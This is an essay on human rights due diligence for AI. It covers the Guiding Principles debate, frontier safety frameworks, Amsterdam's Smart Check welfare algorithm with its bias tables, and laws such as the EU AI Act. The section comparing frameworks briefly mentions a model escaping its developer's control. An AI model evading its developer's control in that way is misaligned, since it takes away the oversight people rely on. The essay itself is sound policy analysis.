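The Guardian also reported that Microsoft's engineers had helped the unit set up a separate, secured area of Azure. That looks like contributing to the surveillance if the engineers knew what the area was for, but "directly linked" describes Microsoft's role better if they thought they were doing routine security work.

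The developer of a general-purpose model faces the same question, since its customers do most of the harm. Ruggie's 2017 comments on banks are the best guide. He described a continuum between contribution and direct link, where a company's position depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its precautions were. Under that approach, if a developer tested whether its image model would undress people in photographs and blocked that use, it is only directly linked to the first few cases in which users get round the block. If it learns of the workaround and leaves the model unchanged, it begins to contribute to the harm.

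### The dispute over "due diligence"

Ruggie took the term "due diligence" from lawyers and business people, who used it to mean different things. *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles* (Bonnitcha and McCorquodale, 2017) argues that the Principles mix the two meanings.

Human rights lawyers use "due diligence" to mean a standard of conduct by which courts judge states. The idea goes back to the prudent head of household in Roman law and survives in the modern law of negligence. Business people use the term for a process of investigation, such as when the buyer of a factory has the soil tested for old pollution to avoid overpaying or inheriting a lawsuit.

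Principle 17 describes due diligence as a process. Yet when Ruggie presented the Principles in 2011, he wrote that companies "should act with due diligence to avoid infringing the rights of others", which sounds like a standard. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale warned that this ambiguity could lead companies to think that carrying out the process discharges their whole responsibility. They also warned that victims can't tell when a company owes them a remedy, because it is unclear whether a careful company has done anything wrong.

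Their solution was to treat a company much as international law treats a state. A company would be responsible for its own harm, however careful it had been, but for harm by its business partners only if it had failed to take reasonable care. The text of the Principles gives this reading good support. Under Principle 13, companies should "avoid" harm through their own activities but only "seek to prevent" harm by others. Under Principle 22, which does not mention fault, they should help remedy harm they have caused.

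They also had a practical argument, because the company usually holds the evidence of carelessness. They argued that it would have been wrong to make victims of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, prove that the plant's owner had neglected its safety systems. People harmed by an AI model would find such proof even harder to get, since they would need the developer's training data and test records.

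Ruggie and Sherman rejected both the criticism and the proposed solution. They argued that a company's responsibility rests on a social norm rather than the law on states, so the history of due diligence in that law is irrelevant. The Principles define their own kind of due diligence, which covers risks to people and not just to the company. They admitted that one passage in an earlier report "may have been infelicitous", but said that in their experience companies found the process difficult rather than confusing.

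Ruggie and Sherman's main objection was that Bonnitcha and McCorquodale's proposal would demand too little of companies. It divided harm into a company's own and that of third parties, whereas the Principles recognise three kinds of involvement. Under the Principles, a company that contributes to harm by a third party has a responsibility to help remedy it. Ruggie and Sherman feared that the proposal would let such a company avoid this responsibility by showing that it had carried out due diligence.

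This last criticism seems partly unfair. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale put Principle 13(a) on the strict side of their distinction, and that paragraph covers contributing to harm as well as causing it. But their terms "own" and "third-party" harm obscure this, and most harm involving AI is hard to place in either category because it combines one company's model with another company's decision. They were right that the original wording was unclear, since its main author still had to explain it at such length six years later.

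### When a careful company still does harm

Suppose the company with the companion chatbot did everything properly. It consulted teenagers and psychiatrists, delayed the launch to fix the problems they found, and tested the product for months. But the chatbot has a fault that appears only after several weeks of daily conversation, and a 15-year-old girl ends up in hospital after it encourages her to stop eating.

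If due diligence were simply a standard of conduct, the company would have met its responsibility and would owe her nothing under the Principles. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale reject that result. Ruggie and Sherman hold that a company's responsibility results from its involvement in harm, which also implies that the company should help her. The dispute therefore makes little difference when a company causes the harm itself.

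This disagreement matters more when another company is involved. For example, the developer might license its model to the maker of a diet app, who switches off the safeguards, and the girl is harmed while using the app. The developer had checked this customer and forbidden such changes in the contract. In Bonnitcha and McCorquodale's view, the developer has met its responsibility for the app maker's conduct, provided it also acts reasonably once it finds out. Ruggie and Sherman would first ask whether the developer contributed to the harm. It probably did if it had made the safeguards easy to remove and knew that customers were removing them, and it should then help to remedy the harm.

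So the decisive question is whether the developer contributed to the harm or was only linked to it. Ruggie's comments on banks suggest that the answer depends partly on the quality of the company's precautions. Care is therefore still a kind of standard, although he insists that the Principles describe a process. This is sensible, because it would be odd to put a developer that tested for a danger in the same category as one that ignored it. But it also gives companies a strong reason to keep records that make them look careful.

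According to the commentary to Principle 17, due diligence should help a company facing legal claims, but companies should not assume that it will "automatically and fully absolve them from liability".

### What companies do in practice

It is hard to establish how many AI companies do any of this. In its 2025 report, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that many businesses were still at an early stage of understanding how the AI they use affects human rights. Its chair told the Council that many states and businesses buy and deploy AI without adequate safeguards, according to a summary by GCHRAGD (2025), a human rights organisation in Geneva. The group relied on written submissions, interviews and consultations, which can reveal a common failing but not the percentage of companies that share it. It also studied companies that use AI, not those that develop it.

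A proper count needs a fixed list of companies and a fixed set of questions. The 2020 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark used both to score about 230 large companies, in industries such as farming, clothing, mining and electronics, on what they had published. Nearly half scored zero for human rights due diligence, though that result is old and provides little information about AI.

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that scores technology companies in a similar way, is more relevant because one of its indicators is whether a company assesses how its algorithms affect human rights. But its 2025 edition covered 14 big digital platforms, such as Google, Meta and Tencent, and left out specialised AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also scores companies only on what they disclose, so a company gets no credit for assessments it keeps private, however thorough they are.

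Even counting published assessments is difficult, because it isn't obvious what to include. In 2019 Google published a summary of an outside assessment of one product, a tool for recognising celebrities in videos. In 2022 Meta released a short summary of an assessment of its services in India but withheld the full text, which angered the groups that had taken part. Counting both as published assessments would make the industry look more open than it is.

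Companies' own accounts are more favourable but hard to check. Sustainable Brands reported that Alex Walden, Google's head of human rights, described training, internal guidance and an effort to carry out assessments at "speed and scale". At the same session, Mark Hodge of Shift, which specialises in the Guiding Principles, called on Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic to take the lead in human rights due diligence, which suggests that they were not already doing it well.

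A 2025 report from the High Commissioner's office explains how companies that design, develop and implement AI can apply the Principles, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Companies can also use the OECD's 2026 guidance.

### Comparison with frontier safety frameworks

The large AI laboratories have been much more willing to publish frontier safety frameworks. These set out which dangerous abilities a company will test its most advanced models for, and what safeguards it will need if a model has them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the companies' published policies in 2025 and counted twelve companies with such a framework.

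The frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework later that year.

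The asylum seeker sent back to a torturer has not suffered severe harm by OpenAI's definition, though her case would be among the most urgent under the Guiding Principles. The frameworks also leave out discrimination, police surveillance and the pay of data workers. Laboratories address some of these subjects elsewhere, for example by reporting tests for bias and child safety when they release a model, or by banning certain uses in their terms of service. But in those documents they rarely commit to holding back a model if the test results are bad.

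Human rights assessments, by contrast, tend to miss catastrophic risks. The Principles don't exclude catastrophes, and an engineered epidemic would violate the right to life on a vast scale. In practice, though, assessors usually start with an existing product, a particular country and groups of people they can talk to. That works poorly for an ability that nobody has misused yet, or for a model that escapes its developer's control. Human rights consultants also usually can't tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

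The frameworks' most useful feature is that they set thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to explain away a danger when the launch date is near. A developer could make a similar promise about human rights, such as not selling a face-matching model to police until its error rates for different skin colours are close together. This would work for many of the most common failures but not for every right, since whether an interference with privacy is lawful often depends on who is watching whom, and why. The laboratories could also adopt the Guiding Principles' rule that a grave harm to one person counts.

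### The objection that it is only paperwork

Bonnitcha and McCorquodale report that other scholars worry due diligence encourages "tick-box" exercises, which let a company claim to follow the Principles without changing anything. They cite a 2012 guide from the oil and gas industry that presented due diligence as good practice but did not cover remedy. A more recent warning is Microsoft's first review of its work for Israel, which missed what journalists found within months, though there is no reason to think the review was a sham. AI may make the problem worse, since a language model can write a plausible impact assessment in a few minutes.

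Ruggie and Sherman reply that human rights due diligence, as the Principles define it, requires a company to identify harm to particular people and act on it, so paperwork alone doesn't qualify. A company that skips this process can neither know nor show that it respects human rights. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't show that companies will follow it.

Bonnitcha and McCorquodale have the better reply. If a company is responsible for the harm it causes regardless of how well it documents its assessments, an assessment helps it only by preventing harm. Where the law does accept due diligence as a defence, courts can examine the quality of the work as well as the paperwork. They give the example of American securities law, under which a director can escape liability for false statements to investors only by showing that he investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds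 to believe the statements were true. The Guiding Principles have no court that could examine an AI company's due diligence in this way, so the reply holds only where national law provides one.

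## Both duties applied to one system: a tool that scores welfare claims

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam designed, tested and abandoned Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city took more care than most public bodies and gave journalists its code and test results, so the case shows what even a careful state body can get wrong.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

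A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more faulty applications among them and save €2.4 million a year.

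Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, from a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes how the model worked. It calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation. The city chose a type of model whose scores officials can explain. It left out gender, nationality and age, and it left out postcodes because they can reveal ethnic origin.

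The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been harsher on migrants, the model could learn to be harsher too. Officials had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of actual claimants.

The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also assessed the project's impact on human rights and described the project in a public register. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

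The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, opposed the project. It persuaded the city to remove age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for the whole experiment to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

### What the bias tests found

The city first ran the model on a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published four ways of comparing the results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens.

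| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

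Lighthouse Reports explains that if the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, improving one of these measures makes another worse. Choosing a measure is therefore a political decision about who bears the mistakes. But Amsterdam's elected council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, years after work had begun.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data, which almost eliminated the gap. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to their sound ones, and did the reverse for people with Western nationalities.

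### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias.

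The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published its analysis and data. But its comparison of the model with caseworkers also has a weakness. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

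Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 18.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. His team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

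Stopping was the right decision legally as well as politically. A public body may use a method that burdens one group more than another only if it has an objective and reasonable justification. Better detection of errors might have justified the tool, but it was no better than caseworkers, so there was no benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the decision meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own tests had found to be biased. The ban on discrimination applies equally to them, but the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

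### The court ruling on SyRI

Smart Check would have done fairly well on the legal test that an earlier Dutch system failed. That system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), combined government data such as tax, housing and benefits records to identify people who might be committing fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

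The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. But the risk indicators and the model were secret, and officials did not tell people that the system had flagged them, so nobody could easily contest a flag. The judges also found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" for SyRI, and no independent body reviewed each project in advance to decide whether it needed all that data.

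The court found that nobody could check whether SyRI's risk of discrimination was under control, and that a human check for mistakes did not make up for this. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated. A city that can't explain or test its scoring tool is therefore in legal trouble before anyone proves bias.

Under the SyRI judgment, a city may still use risk profiles if it has proper safeguards. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) is more critical of risk profiling as a whole, and its subtitle calls the practice "a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality".

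### An invented example with a vendor

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it was both developer and deployer. In this invented example, a city buys a scoring tool from a private vendor. Each year the city receives 8,000 claims from group A, the majority, and 2,000 from group B, an ethnic minority. In both groups, 5% of claims are fraudulent, and the tool catches 80% of them. But it wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in group A and 15% in group B.

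| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 5% of 8,000 = 400 | 5% of 2,000 = 100 |
| Honest claims | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 80% of 400 = 320 | 80% of 100 = 80 |
| Honest claims flagged | 5% of 7,600 = 380 | 15% of 1,900 = 285 |
| All flags | 700 | 365 |
| Share of flags that are right | 320 ÷ 700 = about 46% | 80 ÷ 365 = about 22% |

Group B makes a fifth of the claims but receives 43% of the wrong flags. Almost four in five of the flagged claims from group B come from honest people.

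The vendor could truthfully advertise the tool as 92% accurate, because it classifies 9,235 of the 10,000 claims correctly. But a tool that flagged no one would be 95% accurate, since 95% of claimants are honest.

Random checks are a better comparison. If the city investigated 1,065 claims at random, the same number as the tool flags, it would find only about 53 cases of fraud instead of 400. It would also investigate about 809 honest people in group A instead of 380, but about 202 in group B instead of 285. Honest people in group B would therefore be better off with random checks than with the tool.

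The vendor can't blame group B's higher error rate on the conflict between fairness measures, because the true rate of fraud is the same in both groups. If the vendor cut that error rate to 5% without catching less fraud, the tool would flag only 95 honest people in group B, and 46% of flags in each group would be correct. Suppose the error rate is higher mainly because the tool treats frequent changes of address as suspicious, and people in group B often rent by the month.

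### What the city and the vendor should have done

The table divides the work between the city, acting here as part of the state, and the vendor.

| Stage | City | Vendor | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide whether it needs scores at all, and consult claimants | Ask what will happen to people with a high score | Impact assessment, with a reason for each variable |
| Data | Investigate a random sample of claims to learn the true rate of fraud | Look for groups that past investigators treated unfairly | Description of the data and its gaps |
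| Testing | Set the largest acceptable gap between groups before seeing results | Measure errors separately for each group | Test report with the number of people in each category |
| Purchase | Require access for auditors and a right to suspend the tool | Disclose the 5% and 15% error rates | Contract with the test report attached |
| Use | Tell claimants about the score and have an official examine each flagged claim afresh | Supply reasons for each score that officials can understand | Log of scores, reasons and decisions |
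| Monitoring | Count wrong flags by group and check some unflagged claims | Investigate complaints and correct faults | Monthly error counts and a list of changes |
| Withdrawal | Reopen decisions that relied on the tool | Warn other customers and preserve old versions | Letters to claimants and an archive of the system |

Records are useful only if they include bad results. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register lists the tool as out of use, but it still describes the model as better than staff at judging applications and omits the pilot's results.

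The city might have to stop the project at the design stage. If checking each form for missing documents would catch most of the errors, scoring everyone's personal data isn't necessary, and the interference with privacy is unlawful even if the scores are fair. The vendor should also ask what happens after a claim is flagged, because a wrong flag does much more harm if it stops a claimant's rent money than if it leads an official to phone her.

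Once the city has the test results, it must not start using the tool as it stands. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the state then has to rebut. The city would find this very hard, because it can't argue that there is more fraud in group B, and it could ask the vendor to remove the address variable and test again. The vendor should not sell the tool until it has made that change and retested it.

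Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI quoted by Pulitzer Center, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. If the city's caseworkers wrongly flagged 20% of honest claimants in group B, they would flag 380 people, 95 more than the tool would, so refusing the tool would leave group B worse off. That comparison could justify using the tool for a short time if nothing better were available, but it can't justify leaving in a fault that the vendor knows how to remove.

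Suppose the vendor hid the test results and the city found the gap only after it started using the tool. If claims were spread evenly over the year, the first month would produce about 24 wrong flags among 158 honest claimants in group B, and 32 among 633 in group A. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the city should suspend the tool as soon as investigators have closed those cases. If it kept using the tool after that, it would be discriminating knowingly, although its earlier ignorance would not have made the discrimination lawful.

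After switching the tool off, the city still has to find the people whose claims it wrongly refused and restore their money. It can find them only if it kept the log. It would be wrong to wait for complaints, because an honest claimant may never learn that a score led to the investigation.

### Where the two duties overlap and where they leave gaps

The duties of the city and the vendor overlap most in testing. Both need the error rates for each group, and a single thorough report can serve both. Each can also put pressure on the other, since the city can refuse to pay for a biased tool and the vendor can refuse to supply a city that ignores its warnings. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends that businesses with the same AI supplier share information and jointly press the supplier. Cities could do the same, and small cities would gain the most.

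The overlap also lets the vendor and the city each treat the problem as the other's responsibility. The Working Group cites the case of Spain's football league, which was fined over the alleged lack of a data protection assessment for biometric identification in stadiums. The league replied that it wasn't responsible for processing the data. Similarly, a vendor can argue that it only supplies scores, and the city can argue that it only follows them.

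A more serious gap is that the city may lack the information to detect discrimination for which it is responsible, while the vendor, which may have that information, isn't bound by the treaty. A contract can close this gap if the city insists on access to the information before signing. If it signs without access, the vendor has little reason to grant it later. The Working Group believes that transparency about algorithms should take precedence over trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high.

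Neither duty does much to make officials question what they are using an algorithm to find. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. The duty to fulfil the right to social security gives a city a reason to look for these people but doesn't prescribe how. The vendor has no responsibility to develop such a product, and will probably build whatever cities pay for.

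### If the vendor uses another company's model

Now suppose the vendor builds its tool on a general-purpose language model from another company. The model reads claimants' letters and rates how consistent their stories are. The error rates stay the same, but part of the cause is now that the model tends to misread letters by people writing in a second language, who are more common in group B.

To measure this effect, the vendor has translators rewrite the letters in standard language and repeats the test. Group B's error rate falls from 15% to 7%, and its wrong flags fall from 285 to 133, so the model's difficulty with these letters accounts for 152 wrong flags. At group A's error rate, group B would still have had 95. The remaining 38 come from the address variable and any other faults in the vendor's own work.

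The city is still responsible for the discrimination, whoever made the component that caused it. The vendor is still responsible for its whole product, because it chose the model and could have tested it on claimants' letters. The model company's responsibility is narrower and doesn't cover the address variable, the threshold for a flag or the city's decision to stop someone's payments.

The model supplier's responsibility for the 152 wrong flags depends on whether it contributed to them or is only linked to them. A company that offers its model to public bodies should test how well the model reads second-language writing and tell customers the results. If the supplier hid poor results, it contributed to the harm and should help put it right. If it clearly warned the vendor and the vendor ignored the warning, the supplier is probably only linked to the harm and should press the vendor to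 fix the tool.

The model company also needs a way to hear about such problems, since it may never see a claim file. The High Commissioner's office recommended in 2025 that AI companies set up effective grievance mechanisms, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. A model company's mechanism should accept complaints from people who aren't its customers, because a claimant has no contract with the company and may not know its name.

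The company should announce model updates in advance and keep the old version available long enough for the vendor to repeat the test. If the company withdraws the old version without notice, the city should suspend scoring until it has new test results.

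## What the resolution asks of national laws and regulators

In the welfare example, most of the safeguards depended on a careful city and a well-written contract. A national law could make them compulsory. In resolution 63/15, the Council made several requests to the governments that would write such a law.

### The requests to states

Yuval Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI contains five requests that concern legislators and regulators.

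| Request | Verb in Shany's summary | One way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Take account of what AI does to human rights when developing regulatory frameworks | States are "called upon to consider" | Attach a human rights analysis to an AI bill |
| Deal with AI's negative effects on human rights | States are called upon "to take appropriate measures" | Extend discrimination law to automated decisions |
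| Allow for different national contexts and capacities | Governance measures "should factor in" | Begin with the riskiest public systems |
| Involve other states in AI regulation | Measures should "promote" | Let neighbouring regulators comment on a draft standard |
| Give people access to information about AI systems | Measures should "ensure" | Publish a register of the systems that public bodies use |

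In UN drafting, "calls upon" is firmer than "encourages" and softer than "urges", but none of them creates an obligation. The verb that follows these phrases matters more. If an interior ministry attaches two pages on privacy to a bill that allows live facial recognition on every street, it has considered human rights, which meets the first request. It has not met the second, because a measure has to do something about the harm. However, the Council left each government to decide which measures are "appropriate".

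La Télé describes most of the resolution in stricter terms than Shany does. The exception is the first request, under which states are only "priés de considérer" ("asked to consider") AI's effects on rights when they launch new legislation. According to La Télé, states must also fight discrimination, and someone must be responsible when AI does harm.

The UN Human Rights Council had already reiterated the importance of respecting human rights in "national, regional and international regulatory frameworks and legislation" in the preamble to its 2021 resolution on digital technologies. In Resolution 63/15, the Council makes this an operative request, asking governments to consider human rights whenever they create such frameworks. The General Assembly had gone further in one respect in 2024, when it encouraged states to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks",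 as quoted by IISD, a think tank on sustainable development.

A member of parliament would get more help from *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), a draft resolution from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of parliaments. It calls on parliaments to provide strong legal frameworks, with accountability and a way for people to seek recourse. Like the Human Rights Council's resolution, it isn't binding, but it is addressed to the people who vote on laws. The diplomats in Geneva speak for governments, which may have little control over their parliaments.

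### What the Council left out

Neither Shany's summary nor the Swiss report mentions a request for states to pass an AI law, set up a regulator, license developers or make impact assessments compulsory. The two accounts disagree about a ban on unlawful systems, which only the Swiss agency reports. Neither gives a deadline for states. The dates in La Télé's report are for the UN's own work, with a Council discussion in June 2027 and a report from the High Commissioner's office within a year.

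There is a good case for leaving licensing out of the resolution. Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The same rules require the chatbot's output to uphold "core socialist values". A government that decides which models people may use can also control what those models produce. A general UN request for licensing would have helped governments justify that kind of law as well as safety inspections.

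The resolution's lack of a deadline is harder to defend, because without one nobody can show that a state is late. A date in a non-binding text places very little burden on a government, and UN bodies have set dates before. UNESCO's members, for example, report every four years on how they apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

The request on access to information is the most useful of the five to ordinary people, but it is vague. It could mean a public list of government systems, a notice to someone whose loan application a program has scored, or a researcher's right to see test results. A state could arguably provide "information about AI systems" by publishing a brochure about its AI strategy. The High Commissioner's office had recommended something much more specific, a register of public-sector systems together with the assessments behind them.

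### National contexts and capacities

The request to allow for "different national contexts and capacities" could be a fair concession to poorer states or an excuse that any state could use.

It is fair to ask less of states with fewer means, and most members of the resolution's core group are developing countries. Due diligence already depends on a state's means, and a rule that expected as much from a small regulator as from a large one would only produce paperwork. Velez, reviewing the session for the International Commission of Jurists, approves of the resolution's insistence that technical capacity should not be concentrated in a few hands. The civil society groups in ISHR's statement note that the resolution acknowledges how unevenly countries and populations have adopted AI. If a few rich countries hold most of the expertise, it makes sense to expect more of them.

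Velez also criticises Russia, China, Eritrea and Cuba for treating technical cooperation as a substitute for scrutiny, although he is writing about UN investigations of particular countries rather than AI. A government could misuse the AI clause in the same way, by responding to questions about its surveillance cameras with requests for training.

Governments can use "contexts" as an excuse more easily than "capacities". Outsiders can roughly check whether a country lacks capacity by counting inspectors or looking at a budget. "Context" can mean almost anything, including a country's politics, religion or security situation, and rich countries can invoke it too. In 2025 Hungary let its police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. The Hungarian government had enough money and staff to respect the marchers' rights, but it could have appealed to its national context.

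States settled the legal side of this argument at the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. Their declaration accepted that "national and regional particularities" must be borne in mind, but that every state has to protect all human rights regardless of its political, economic and cultural system. Shany's summary is consistent with that, because the governance measures should reflect a country's situation while the rights stay the same.

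A practical test is whether more money or staff would solve the problem. Nepal may be unable to audit a foreign company's hiring software, so the clause gives it a fair reason to begin with something cheaper, such as a law requiring employers to explain rejections. Egypt's 2020 data protection law, by contrast, exempts personal data held by national security bodies, including the interior ministry. Technical help wouldn't change that, because the government chose the exemption. Governments also usually spend less by respecting people's privacy than by spying on them.

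The clause is fair in law, but governments could still use it as an excuse because the Council didn't ask them to explain which limits on their capacity they were relying on. Asking for this explanation would have kept the allowance for Nepal while making it awkward for other governments to use.

### Existing laws compared with "design to use"

Several laws and one treaty already cover much of what the Council intended. The table includes laws from Greece and Egypt, two members of the core group.

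| Law | Stages | Who has duties | Main exemptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Design to monitoring, and keeping records afterwards | Developers, deployers, importers and distributors | Military, defence and national security; most research before release | In force since August 2024; most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Whole lifecycle | States that ratify it | National defence; national security; most research | Open for signature since September 2024; not in force in early 2026 |
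| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Development and supply, with some duties during use | Companies that develop AI or offer products built on it | Systems used only for defence or national security | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least the first year |
| Greece's Law 4961/2022 | Purchase and use | Public bodies and their suppliers; medium and large companies | The ministries that run the armed forces and the police | AI provisions in force since January 2023 |
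| Egypt's Law 151/2020 on personal data | Data collection and use | Organisations that process personal data electronically | National security bodies, including the interior ministry | In force since 2020; detailed rules issued in November 2025 |

All five exempt defence or national security in some form, the areas where the Council's clause on international law is broadest. CIVICUS's *AI governance* also finds significant gaps on military and surveillance uses in the AI Act and the UN's new AI bodies. Governments exempt from an AI law are still bound by their human rights treaties, but no AI regulator checks the systems that can do people the most harm.

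### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It has banned a few practices since February 2025, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing.

These duties come closer than those in any other law to covering "design to use". Many fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias, design the system so that a person can oversee it, and write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. After release, it must monitor the system, report serious incidents and correct faults. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

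Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must do before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe:

- the process in which they will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how to complain

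The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, and updates the assessment if anything important changes.

Article 27's duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that filters job applications with AI doesn't have to do one, even though the Act treats its software as high-risk. The Act's binding text doesn't require deployers to consult the people affected, and the authority doesn't have to approve the result before use begins. Article 27 also doesn't set a level of risk at which the deployer must stop. Amsterdam did more than Article 27 requires when it consulted its Participation Council and tested Smart Check for bias.

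The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard, but the delay leaves people who apply for jobs or benefits in the meantime without the protection. The same deal also amended the Act to ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

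Systems already in use get a second delay. A high-risk system on the market before the new date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A city that bought the welfare tool from the previous section today might therefore run it for more than three and a half years without an assessment under Article 27. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, and the SyRI judgment shows that such law can be enough to stop a system, though stopping SyRI took a lawsuit.

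The Act's research exemption also excludes much of a developer's laboratory work, and the Act has little on what a deployer should do when switching off a system. In a 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the Working Group on Business and Human Rights found significant gaps in the laws on buying and deploying AI, even after taking into account the EU Act and the Council of Europe's convention.

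### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the only treaty in the table, and the only text there whose own terms cover the whole AI lifecycle. It requires states to assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to prevent or reduce them. States must also assess whether to impose a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights. That duty is modest, but it goes further than what Shany reports from resolution 63/15.

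The convention also handles differences between countries better. Under Article 1, a state's measures should vary with how severe and likely the harm is. A poor country and a rich one would both have to take more care over a police database than over a tourist chatbot. The convention doesn't mention national contexts, perhaps because the states that drafted it were mostly wealthy.

The convention is weakest on the private sector. States must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". The drafters included this choice mainly to keep the United States involved, and critics pointed out that a government could use it to do very little about the companies that build most AI.

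The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, ratify it. In early 2026, a year and a half after it opened for signature, too few had done so. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the United States have all signed, but a signature shows only an intention to consider ratifying. The US signed under President Biden, so its ratification now looks very unlikely.

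### South Korea and Greece

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, which covers areas such as health care, hiring, loans and eligibility for public services. For high-impact systems, companies also need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results as far as technically possible, and a person to supervise. Developers of the largest models have separate safety duties.

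The Act is much less strict than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, compared with €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's high-risk rules. A company needs only to "endeavour" to assess a high-impact system's effect on fundamental rights. As an incentive, however, state bodies should give preference to products that have been assessed. This could matter more than the fine to a company that hopes to sell to the government.

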